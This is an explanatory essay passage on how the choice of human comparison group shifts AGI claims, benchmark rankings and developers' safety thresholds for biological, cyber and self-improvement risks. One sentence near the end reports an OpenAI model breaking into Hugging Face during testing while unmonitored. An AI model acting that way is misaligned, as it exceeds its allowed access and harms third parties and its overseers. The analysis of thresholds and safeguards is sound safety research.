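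The difficulty is deciding what to count. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person who finished a level. But it had read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, and the score doesn't account for this. Counting that text against the model would make it look extremely inefficient, but then it would be fair to count a person's schooling too, and perhaps the millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. Chollet built tests that need only basic knowledge that everyone has, such as counting and the idea of an object. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't settle how to count a model's training.

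### A measure with no people in it

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to do without a human standard. They wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies and robots. They rejected anything like an IQ score, which ranks a person against a group, because some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others and the comparison group would keep changing as technology advanced.

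They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. Rewards replace instructions, as they do when people train animals. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^−*K*(*μ*)^ *V*(*π*, *μ*),

with these symbols:

- *π* is the agent, meaning its rule for choosing actions.
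- *μ* is an environment, and the sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could produce, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ(*π*), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

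Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Here is how two agents would compare if there were only three environments:

| Shortest program | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.128** | **0.104** |

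Agent B does better in two of the three environments, including a perfect result in the hardest, but Agent A wins because it is better in the simplest.

Nobody can calculate the real score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and there is no general way to find *K*(*μ*). To show that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always tell whether a program will ever stop. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness built a practical approximation that tests agents on a random sample of short programs.

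The measure also depends on the programming language used to describe each environment. A description might take 10 bits in one language and 20 in another, which changes the environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unfortunate choice of language can make even very poor agents score well. So even a definition that doesn't refer to people requires a judgement about which tasks matter.

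The score is also hard to use without a human reference point. Nobody knows what a person would score, so a result of 0.3 could be far above human ability or far below it. Tasks that people care about, such as treating a patient, would take very long programs to describe and so have almost no weight. The formula can in principle rank two agents, but it sets no threshold for AGI, and choosing one would probably mean measuring how well people do.

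In a 2025 overview of the field, the researcher Michael Timothy Bennett also defines AGI by a human role. He treats intelligence as the ability to adapt, and AGI as an "artificial scientist". This is close to Hassabis's idea, but it emphasizes doing research instead of matching one famous discovery. Bennett doesn't set a human score or specify how good a scientist the machine has to be.

### Can the bar always be raised?

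The main objection to using an idealized human as the standard is that critics can always pick another achievement from human history and demand that AI match it. Once AI solves famous problems, they can ask it to pose new ones, and then to found a new branch of physics. Hassabis's requirement that AGI have "all" of the brain's abilities makes this worse, since no finite set of tests can show that a system has every one.

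The reply is that the best a human mind could do is a more stable standard than a population average. Discovering general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 is as hard as it ever was, but average performance changes. The psychologist James Flynn found that Americans' performance on IQ tests improved by almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978. A machine that matched the average American of 1932 would have scored about 86 by the standards of 1978, even though its performance had not changed.

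The reply is right about the Einstein test, but less convincing about the definition behind it. Hassabis has consistently demanded a new theory, and said in New Delhi that his definition of AGI "has never changed". But the test's cutoff has been 1901, 1910 and 1911 in different accounts, and he hasn't said how many inventions would be enough. A published list of discoveries, with cutoffs and marking rules, would answer most of the objection. The list would also need an end date, because people keep making new discoveries, some of them now with the help of AI.

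## How much does the choice of human change claims about what AI can do?

One way to measure the effect is to keep an AI's results fixed and change only the people it is compared with. The clearest example comes from old video games.

### Atari: one set of AI scores, two human standards

In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 console from the screen images and the score. It did about as well overall as a professional games tester. Scores in different games aren't comparable, so DeepMind converted each one to a percentage, using a formula given in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*:

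100 × (AI's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score).

Atari game scores are scaled so that random play counts as 0% and the human tester's score as 100%. A later system, Rainbow, had a median score of about 200% across the games, and researchers described such systems as superhuman.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester's score with the human world record for the 58 games where one was available. With this baseline, the median of Rainbow's published scores fell from 200% to 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games.

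They also trained an improved version, Rainbow-IQN. Here is how it did in four games:

| Game | Random play | Tester | World record | Rainbow-IQN | AI (tester = 100%) | AI (record = 100%) | Tester (record = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,669 | 621,535 | 7,385 | 473% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 | 175 | 600% | 20% | 3.4% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 243 | 6,952 | 290,090 | 6,091 | 87% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
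| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 300 | 30 | 5% | 2.3% | 50% |

In Space Invaders, the AI is nearly five times as good as one human and about one-eightieth as good as another. In Bowling, it does badly compared with either human. Its training capped each reward at one point, so a perfect game of strikes was worth no more than a single pin, and the AI learned to avoid strikes.

The last column shows that the tester also fails the stricter standard. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%, the median world record is 4,400%, so in a typical game the tester got about 2.3% of the way from random play to the record. Toromanoff and his co-authors label any AI that gets less than 10% of the way "poor", a label that would also fit this professional games tester. They call the tester's scores a "beginner" baseline, but *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*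 (2026), which still uses the 2015 figures, calls them "professional-human" scores.

The world record is also a demanding comparison because it is the best result anyone has submitted. Players often needed several hours to set it, while researchers usually stopped an AI after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues removed that limit, which raised Rainbow-IQN's median from 2.8% to 3.1%. They also made the games less predictable by sometimes repeating the AI's moves, a handicap the record holders didn't have.

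The record holders are the right comparison for a claim that AI plays better than any human, while the tester is closer to what most people could do with some practice. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) reports that the median for leading systems was 25% to 51% of the way to the record. Those systems were well past the tester but still behind the record holders in most games.

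### Placing people on a scale built for AI

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab made a similar comparison in 2026 for AI in general. It started from a method developed by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which puts AI models and benchmarks on one scale even if no model has taken every test. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

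expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(*C* − *D*)^),

where *a* sets how quickly scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the published results.

The Lab treated each group of people as another model and used the method to estimate the group's capability from its published scores. It then drew a straight line through the scores of the three leading models at each date to see when AI passed each group.

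| Group | Estimated capability | When AI passed it | Published scores listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human (such as online crowd workers) | 0.55 | December 2022 | 3 |
| Skilled generalist (advanced education in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 | 4 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | 3 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | – | 2 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) | 2 |

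GPT-5 scored 2.81, the highest of any model in the database. The AI trend is the same in every row, but the date when AI reaches "human level" varies by almost five years depending on which humans set the baseline.

The dates are less precise than they look. The trend line rises by one point about every 15 months, so an error of half a point in a group's score would move its date by about seven months. The Lab gives a range of May 2027 to March 2028 for top performers, but that range leaves out the uncertainty in the top performers' own score.

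That uncertainty is large because the score rests on two results. One is a top player's 90% on GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a photo was taken. The other is the olympiad gold medalist's 90% on the MATH benchmark. The medalist's score comes from only 20 problems, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. The Lab also records this result as a score on the hardest of MATH's five levels, although the problems came from the whole benchmark.

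The other groups have similar problems. One of the expert scores is an estimate. One of the two committee scores, for a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with each other rather than a test score.

### Eight benchmarks that reverse the ranking

The Lab left out eight of its 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and several tests of common sense, because their designers had made them easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

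The method estimates a benchmark's difficulty mainly from how badly AI models do on it. ARC-AGI is therefore rated very difficult, and people who do well on it get a high capability score. Most of the average human's results come from tests like this, while the skilled generalist's come mostly from hard technical tests, such as GPQA Diamond, where non-experts did no better than guessing. The experts seem less capable than crowd workers because they took different tests.

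The Lab checked this by filling in some of the missing scores, assuming that generalists and experts would get 100% on tests where average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, though the average human's score still seemed too high. The Lab suspects, plausibly, that this is because no average people have taken the hardest tests.

Missing data can't explain everything. A single scale can rank people and AI together only if the same tasks are hard for both, and often they aren't. Dropping the eight benchmarks was reasonable for a study of technical skill, but it removed many of the tests on which people were ahead. The claim that AI passed the average human in December 2022 is therefore about technical and scientific exams. At that time, AI was still far behind ordinary people on ARC-AGI.

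One reader objected that the claim can't be true in any ordinary sense, since average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The Lab replied that it had compared only accuracy on well-defined questions, on which real experts with limited time had done worse than the leading models. Both are right, and a name such as "average score on technical exams" would have avoided the argument.

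### Has AI kept to the forecast?

AI has since moved well beyond the expert level. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, where the better of two expert groups scored 81.2%.

In mathematics, AI also reached the top-performer level well before October 2027. For over a decade, the best result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. In September 2026, a stronger internal OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. After these results, an olympiad medalist's score on 20 contest problems is no longer a useful upper reference point.

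On other tests, it is harder to tell whether AI has passed top performers. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. OpenAI doesn't list a human score for either, so these results could be better or worse than a good professional's. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, can't be compared with the 72.4% that the Lab lists for computer science students, because the students took the original OSWorld and Astra took a newer version that gives partial credit.

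### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived."

Neither of them tied the claim to a definition, a test or a level of evidence, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Both also lead companies that profit from the claim. Aguilera Briones argues that a standard doesn't become false just because its author benefits from it, but does become less suitable as a public standard, though neither leader offered one to examine.

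The AGI Society, a research organization, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed, including the Turing test, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and a set of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would treat success on at least eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. The Society found evidence for several proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. For the Turing test, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

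The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes solution. Astra only helped formalize and check it, and no single system necessarily has all the abilities that several have shown between them. Claims about what "AI" can do often combine the best results of many models, like the pooled score of a group of people. It may be fair to compare these combined results with humanity as a whole, but it's unfair to compare them with one person.

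### What the evidence supported in September 2026

#### Typical adults

Astra did better than typical adults on almost any written exam. When it could keep its reasoning between moves, it also learned the ARC-AGI-3 games more efficiently than most people who finished them. That was a big change from 2025, when the easiest way to show that AI fell short of people was to give it an unfamiliar puzzle.

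But nobody had published results for Astra on all ten of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, or compared it with a representative sample of adults as Burnell and colleagues propose. Long-term memory was especially uncertain. In OpenAI's coding software, Astra could keep searchable notes during long jobs, which helps a great deal in practice, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a workaround for the missing ability. The evidence therefore supported the claim that Astra was better than a typical adult at most things we can test in text, but not that it matched one on every ability.

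#### Experts

Astra outscored experts on many closed questions in their own fields, so Brockman was right by a definition of AGI based on such questions. The evidence was much weaker for OpenAI's definition, which covers most economically valuable work. Few of the professional benchmarks had human scores, and even newer models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

#### Idealized humans

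The claim fails by Hassabis's standard, because Astra had neither produced an important new theory nor controlled a body as an athlete does. Its results on prime numbers were better than any mathematician's, but people had posed the questions.

Researchers' reactions varied in the same way. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and ability as separate, so those early models qualify because they were general, even though they were not very good. A pocket calculator is superhuman but too narrow to qualify. By that definition, AI had reached AGI years before Astra's release.

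Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than people read, instead of needing the whole internet. That is a higher standard than human learning, and Astra falls far short of it. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. His complaint sets a very demanding standard, since he is an expert and the model's speed let him get more done.

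### The sceptics' case

Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote their reply to Chen and colleagues before Astra came out, but their main argument doesn't depend on which person an AI is compared with. They say that matching people's answers isn't enough, because the same answer can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photos with people in them, including photos they hadn't seen before, but few would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people.

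In another reported comparison, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often gave the same final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently, a difference that an accuracy score would not show.

This is a good reason to look beyond a single score, but it doesn't show that AI lacks general intelligence. We can find out whether an unusual process matters by testing the system on unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 was designed for that purpose, and Astra did well on it.

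Some of their other evidence is now outdated. They wrote that AI's mathematical results mainly recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems were open only because they were obscure. That isn't true of the Riemann hypothesis. They also cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That estimate was based on much weaker models, and companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology, so it is weak evidence of what Astra can do.

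Their complaint about reliability is still relevant, because an AI could beat experts on average and yet make mistakes that no sensible person would make. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a test in which Apple researchers asked models to add up the kiwis someone had picked over three days. Some models did worse when the question mentioned that five of the kiwis were a bit small, which doesn't affect the total.

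### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of this problem, in November 2026. It has 544 short, easy questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that test the same skill with different names, layouts or details. Every original is a question that at least one of five leading models from the spring of 2026 had answered incorrectly, and that people had found surprising for an AI to fail. The results therefore show how AI does on easy questions chosen because AI had trouble with them, not how often it makes mistakes on everyday questions.

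Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers. The top five did so for an average of 85.8% of families.

This measure is harsh. Each question's score is the chance that four answers picked at random from its six are all correct, so six correct answers score 100%, five score 33% and four score 7%. The researchers multiply the scores for a family's four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%.

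### Were people held to the same standard?

They were not. Four people answered each original question once. Nobody saw the variants or answered the same question again. The paper acknowledges this, but the numbers it does give allow a rough comparison:

| Standard | People | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is correct | 90.8% | 97.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
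| Four answers to one question are all correct | 63% (four different people) | 97.5% | 94.9% | 91.5% |
| All 16 answers across a family are correct | Not tested | 92.4% | 83.4% | 73.7% |

All four people got 86 of the 136 questions right, which gives the 63%. This isn't quite the same measure as the models' scores, because one careful person answering four times would probably be more consistent than four different people. It also covers only the original questions, though the models scored about as well on the variants. Even so, 16 of the 18 models scored above 63%, and 12 beat the human average on a single attempt.

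The missing figure in the last row should be somewhere between 21% and 90.8%, assuming the variants are as hard for people as the originals and each person has a fixed chance of answering any question in a given family correctly. If that chance were 90.8% for everybody on every family, people would get all 16 right 0.908¹⁶, or 21%, of the time. If instead people always succeeded on some families and always failed on the rest, they would get all 16 right 90.8% of the time.

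The top five models average 85.8%, which is inside that range, so we don't know whether they are more or less reliable than people. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is above the range, but by less than the margin of error. Testing a few dozen people on all the variants, with repeats on different days, would answer the question fairly cheaply.

The human score may also be too low for some purposes. The raters worked without tools, and the reviewer attributed nearly all their errors to slips rather than bad questions. Three out of four people missed or added a letter when asked to list the capital letters in a sentence. Someone with more time and a reason to check would probably do better, as would an AI with tools.

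### Where people and AI make their mistakes

The overall scores don't show the most important difference, which is that people and the models tended to struggle with different kinds of questions. People did worst on arithmetic, symbol manipulation and reasoning, with 76% to 77% correct across all the candidate questions, and best on pictures, with 84%. The models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and AI accuracy was −0.64, so AI tended to do worse in the categories where people did better. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for the models.

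This is strong evidence of jaggedness, even if people weren't tested in the same way as AI, because it concerns the pattern of errors rather than the total. It also means that whoever chooses the mix of questions can decide who scores higher. More counting questions would favour people and more logic questions would favour AI, even if every question were easy.

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or miscounting. Letting the models reason for longer helped a lot with text and symbols but much less with pictures. Newer models have still improved quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 90% of the picture families without an error, compared with 74% for GPT-6 Astra.

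A model that failed one question in a family usually got the other three right every time, so it generally had the skill but failed because of some detail in the question. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once but rarely missed the other three. A second AI checking the first would often miss such errors, whereas a human checker would have different weaknesses.

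## How does the choice of human change safety thresholds?

AI developers also compare models with people when they decide how much protection a model needs. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that further safety measures apply. If the threshold is based on a comparison with the wrong people, those measures can start long before they are needed, or after the model is already dangerous.

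### Which people do developers refer to?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. In each area, OpenAI describes how a model could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It then specifies the ability that would make such harm more likely and tests its models for that ability. An internal group reviews the results and recommends safeguards to the company's leaders, who make the decision. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs them during development too.

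*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of this framework in August 2026. The company was still applying the framework to GPT-6 Astra in September.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses thresholds, but the consequences of crossing one are less automatic than they once were. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

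| Threshold | Human reference point | Starting point for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | A novice with basic relevant training, helped by AI to make a known weapon | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, helped by AI to develop a highly dangerous new threat (or AI that does all the work itself) | – |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | A strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Researchers in 2024 |
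| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or progress five times as fast | Progress in 2024 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, both levels | None | – |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, helped by AI | – |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | One of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, replaced by AI in a well-funded team | AI models of 2023 |
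| Anthropic, automated AI research | Its entire staff of research scientists and engineers, or progress twice as fast | Progress without much help from AI |

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses similar reference points. Its first biology threshold concerns help for people with low to medium resources, and its threshold for automated AI research refers to any Google team working to improve AI.

None of these thresholds refers to the typical adult. Even the "novice" has some technical training, which most adults lack. The thresholds also differ in what they measure, since the novice thresholds concern uplift, or how much better people perform a task with an AI's help than without it, while the research-staff threshold concerns parity, or whether the AI can do the work itself.

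### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows how difficult it is to judge danger from a comparison with experts. Götting and colleagues introduced it in 2025, with 322 questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. Virologists could search the internet and answered only questions in their own specialties, yet they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their specialties.

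Scores have risen since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on the questions that don't need images, on which experts averaged 21.1%. Beam scored 52%, tying for third. On a related test about human pathogens, Beam came first with 61%, while the median expert scored below 31%, again on questions from the expert's own field.

The scoring rule partly explains the low human scores. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if the person marks all of them correctly. An expert who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would get a five-statement question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵). A score of 22% can therefore come from someone who knows much of the material. By the same calculation, the model's score of 52% requires about 88% accuracy on each statement, so the model is still well ahead.

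A low score also doesn't mean that these experts can't do virology. In a laboratory, they can consult colleagues and repeat a failed experiment, while the test gives them one answer per question. The model's 52% may overstate how well it would do over a whole experiment. If an experiment raised five such problems and the model had an independent 52% chance of solving each at the first attempt, it would solve all five only 4% of the time.

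When a model beats the experts, it shows that written advice at least as good as a specialist's is now available across many specialties at once. Before such models, a novice would have had to find several virologists and persuade them to help. That is a reason for concern, but testing whether the advice enables a novice to finish the work requires a different experiment.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

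In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI models. These were leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters that screen conversations turned off.

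Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Five tasks together represented the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, and the study used a virus common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

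| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant. The difference in growing cells was significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The people who stayed that long may have differed between the groups, so this result is weaker evidence than one that includes everyone originally assigned.

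AI users also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. AI probably helped a little, and the trial ruled out a very large effect but not a doubling.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate on the main measure. Researchers would need roughly 250 to 320 people in each group, three to four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

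Users' conversations with the models suggest why good test scores didn't lead to more success. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and AI users thought less of the models' help as the weeks went on.

The trial took place only months after o3 outscored most virologists on the VCT. Beating experts on written questions was a poor guide to how much the models of that period would help a novice in a laboratory. Current models are much stronger and may help novices more, so the finding doesn't show that they are safe.

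### Anthropic's two biology judgments

A model reaches Anthropic's lower biology threshold if it can significantly help someone with a science degree make a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace a world-leading specialist in developing a new weapon. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

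The safeguards for the lower threshold include filters for dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass those filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic first applied these safeguards in May 2025, because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. Hong and colleagues' trial began the following month and found no large benefit to novices. The safeguards therefore probably came before the danger was serious, as they should under a cautious threshold.

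### What does starting too early or too late cost?

A lower human standard triggers safeguards earlier. Suppose a developer plans five releases, each more capable than the last. It doesn't know which will be the first dangerous one, but puts the chances at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%. Once one release is dangerous, all the later ones are too, and safeguards work perfectly once they start. Here are the expected results for three possible thresholds:

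| Safeguards start when a model matches | First protected release | Releases protected needlessly | Dangerous releases left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student with basic training | 1 | 2.8 | 0 |
| A typical expert | 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A leading expert | 5 | 0 | 1.2 |

If leaving a dangerous release unprotected is as bad as protecting a harmless one, the total harm is 2.8 under the student standard and 1.2 under either expert standard. If it is ten times as bad, the student total stays at 2.8, while the two expert totals rise to 3.0 and 12. If it is 100 times as bad, the student total is still 2.8, and the expert totals are 21 and 120.

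There is also a general rule. If a release has a probability *p* of being dangerous, and leaving it unprotected would be *R* times as bad as protecting it needlessly, safeguards are worthwhile when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*).

When *R* is 10, the developer should act once the chance of danger passes 9%. In the example, the second release passes this threshold, with a 15% chance of being dangerous. When *R* is 100, the developer should act at 1%, long before it has good evidence that the model is dangerous.

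This favours low thresholds for weapons that could kill thousands of people, but it doesn't justify every safeguard on every model. Filters can block legitimate biologists, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs. Developers can limit the drawbacks of starting early by using light measures at a low threshold and adding stricter ones later.

### How Anthropic's research threshold moved up

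An older version of Anthropic's policy set a low threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy. The threshold in the version now in force refers to the entire research staff or a doubling of the rate of AI progress.

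There is a good argument for the change, since one automated junior researcher may do little harm, whereas AI that greatly speeds up its own development could quickly produce every other dangerous ability. But the change also raised the threshold just as models were approaching it, and removed an early warning. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier, less demanding thresholds may be sensible. Keeping the junior researcher threshold as one of these would have been better than dropping it.

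The doubling in the rate of progress is hard to measure. It means making two years' progress in one, so if the usual annual gain were ninefold, the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI must raise the overall rate of progress, so the threshold isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told US financial regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't meet it, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's direction and the second is about a single model. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July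 models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement could trigger even later. One way to meet it is to make a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace. If "several" means three, the company would produce about three new generations, or roughly 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, before it had to act.

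The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes this threshold as too permissive and too vague to measure. It proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, and having an independent body run the test. That rule would be clearer and would probably trigger earlier. But METR has measured human times for few tasks that take even a working week, so it would first need a reliable way to measure a two-month horizon.

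### Why AGI is a poor trigger for safety measures

A safety rule that applied only once AI matched people in every ability could take effect years too late, because a single harmful ability can be enough to make a model dangerous.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It reached this threshold without meeting Hassabis's definition of AGI.

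Another OpenAI model had already done real damage during testing, when it broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

The contrast isn't always this sharp, because some harms require several abilities. Making a biological weapon takes practical skill as well as knowledge, and the laboratory trial suggests that a model's knowledge may not make up for a person's lack of practical skill. Even so, a safety rule needs to cover only the abilities that lead to a particular harm.

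### When is uplift a better measure than parity?

A model can be dangerous without matching an expert. Suppose 10,000 people with basic training each have a 1% chance of completing a difficult laboratory project. If AI raises that to 2%, about 100 more will succeed. If AI also raises the success rate of 50 leading experts from 60% to 90%, only 15 more experts will succeed. The model may be much worse than any of the experts and still do most of its damage by helping novices. The experts matter more if they could make something far worse than novices could, which is why developers have separate thresholds for new weapons.

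Matching an expert doesn't prove that an AI is dangerous either, as the laboratory trial shows. For misuse by people, uplift is usually the better measure because it accounts for what those people can already do and how well they use the AI.

Uplift should be measured from a fixed starting point. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by 30% over the previous model, and a developer acts only if the increase from one model to the next reaches 50%. None of the first four models would trigger safeguards, but together they would nearly triple the original rate (1.3⁴ = 2.86). OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a hypothetical world that has only the AI models of 2023.

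The main drawback of uplift trials is that they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use safer tasks that may be easier or harder than the real one.

Absolute ability is a better measure than comparison with humans when the AI can cause the harm itself and researchers can test this directly. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds work this way. If a model can break into a well-protected system on its own, it doesn't matter whether a typical programmer, an expert or nobody could do the same. Human scores can still help researchers judge how hard the target was.

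OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reports that Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and human abilities grow.

Like many definitions of AGI, this proposal doesn't specify whose ability sets the limit. It also matters whether those people may use AI. If human ability includes what people can do with the latest models, each new model raises the limit for the next one. A fixed group of people working without AI would give a firmer limit, though AI has already passed most such groups at many tasks.

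### STREAM's rules for human baselines

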